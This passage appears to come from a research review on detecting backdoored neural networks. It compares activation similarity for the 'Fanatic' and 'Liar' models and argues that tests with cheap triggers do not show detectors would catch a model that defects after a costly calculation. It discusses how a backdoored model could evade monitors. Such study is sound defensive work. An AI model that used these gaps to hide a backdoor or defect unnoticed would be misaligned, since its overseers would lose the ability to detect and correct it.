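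The trace variant has had little direct testing, and none of these run-time detectors uses a record of how the network acquired its backdoor. Haralambiev's measurements suggest that even one earlier copy of the network could help. On weight questions, the Fanatic's final activations had a similarity of 0.71 to the original model's, compared with 0.90 for the Liar's (1 means the same direction). A defender who had kept the original could have noticed that the Fanatic had changed more, even though it scored as less suspicious on the probes. The paper gives no corresponding figures for ordinary questions, so the Fanatic may have changed on those too.

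Expensive triggers have hardly been tested. The triggers in these experiments are names, phrases, visual patterns, a user's profession or the topic of a question. Once the defender knows what to look for, a small classifier could check for most of them in a fraction of a second. A detector's success on such triggers is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a model that defects only after a calculation too long for the monitor to repeat.
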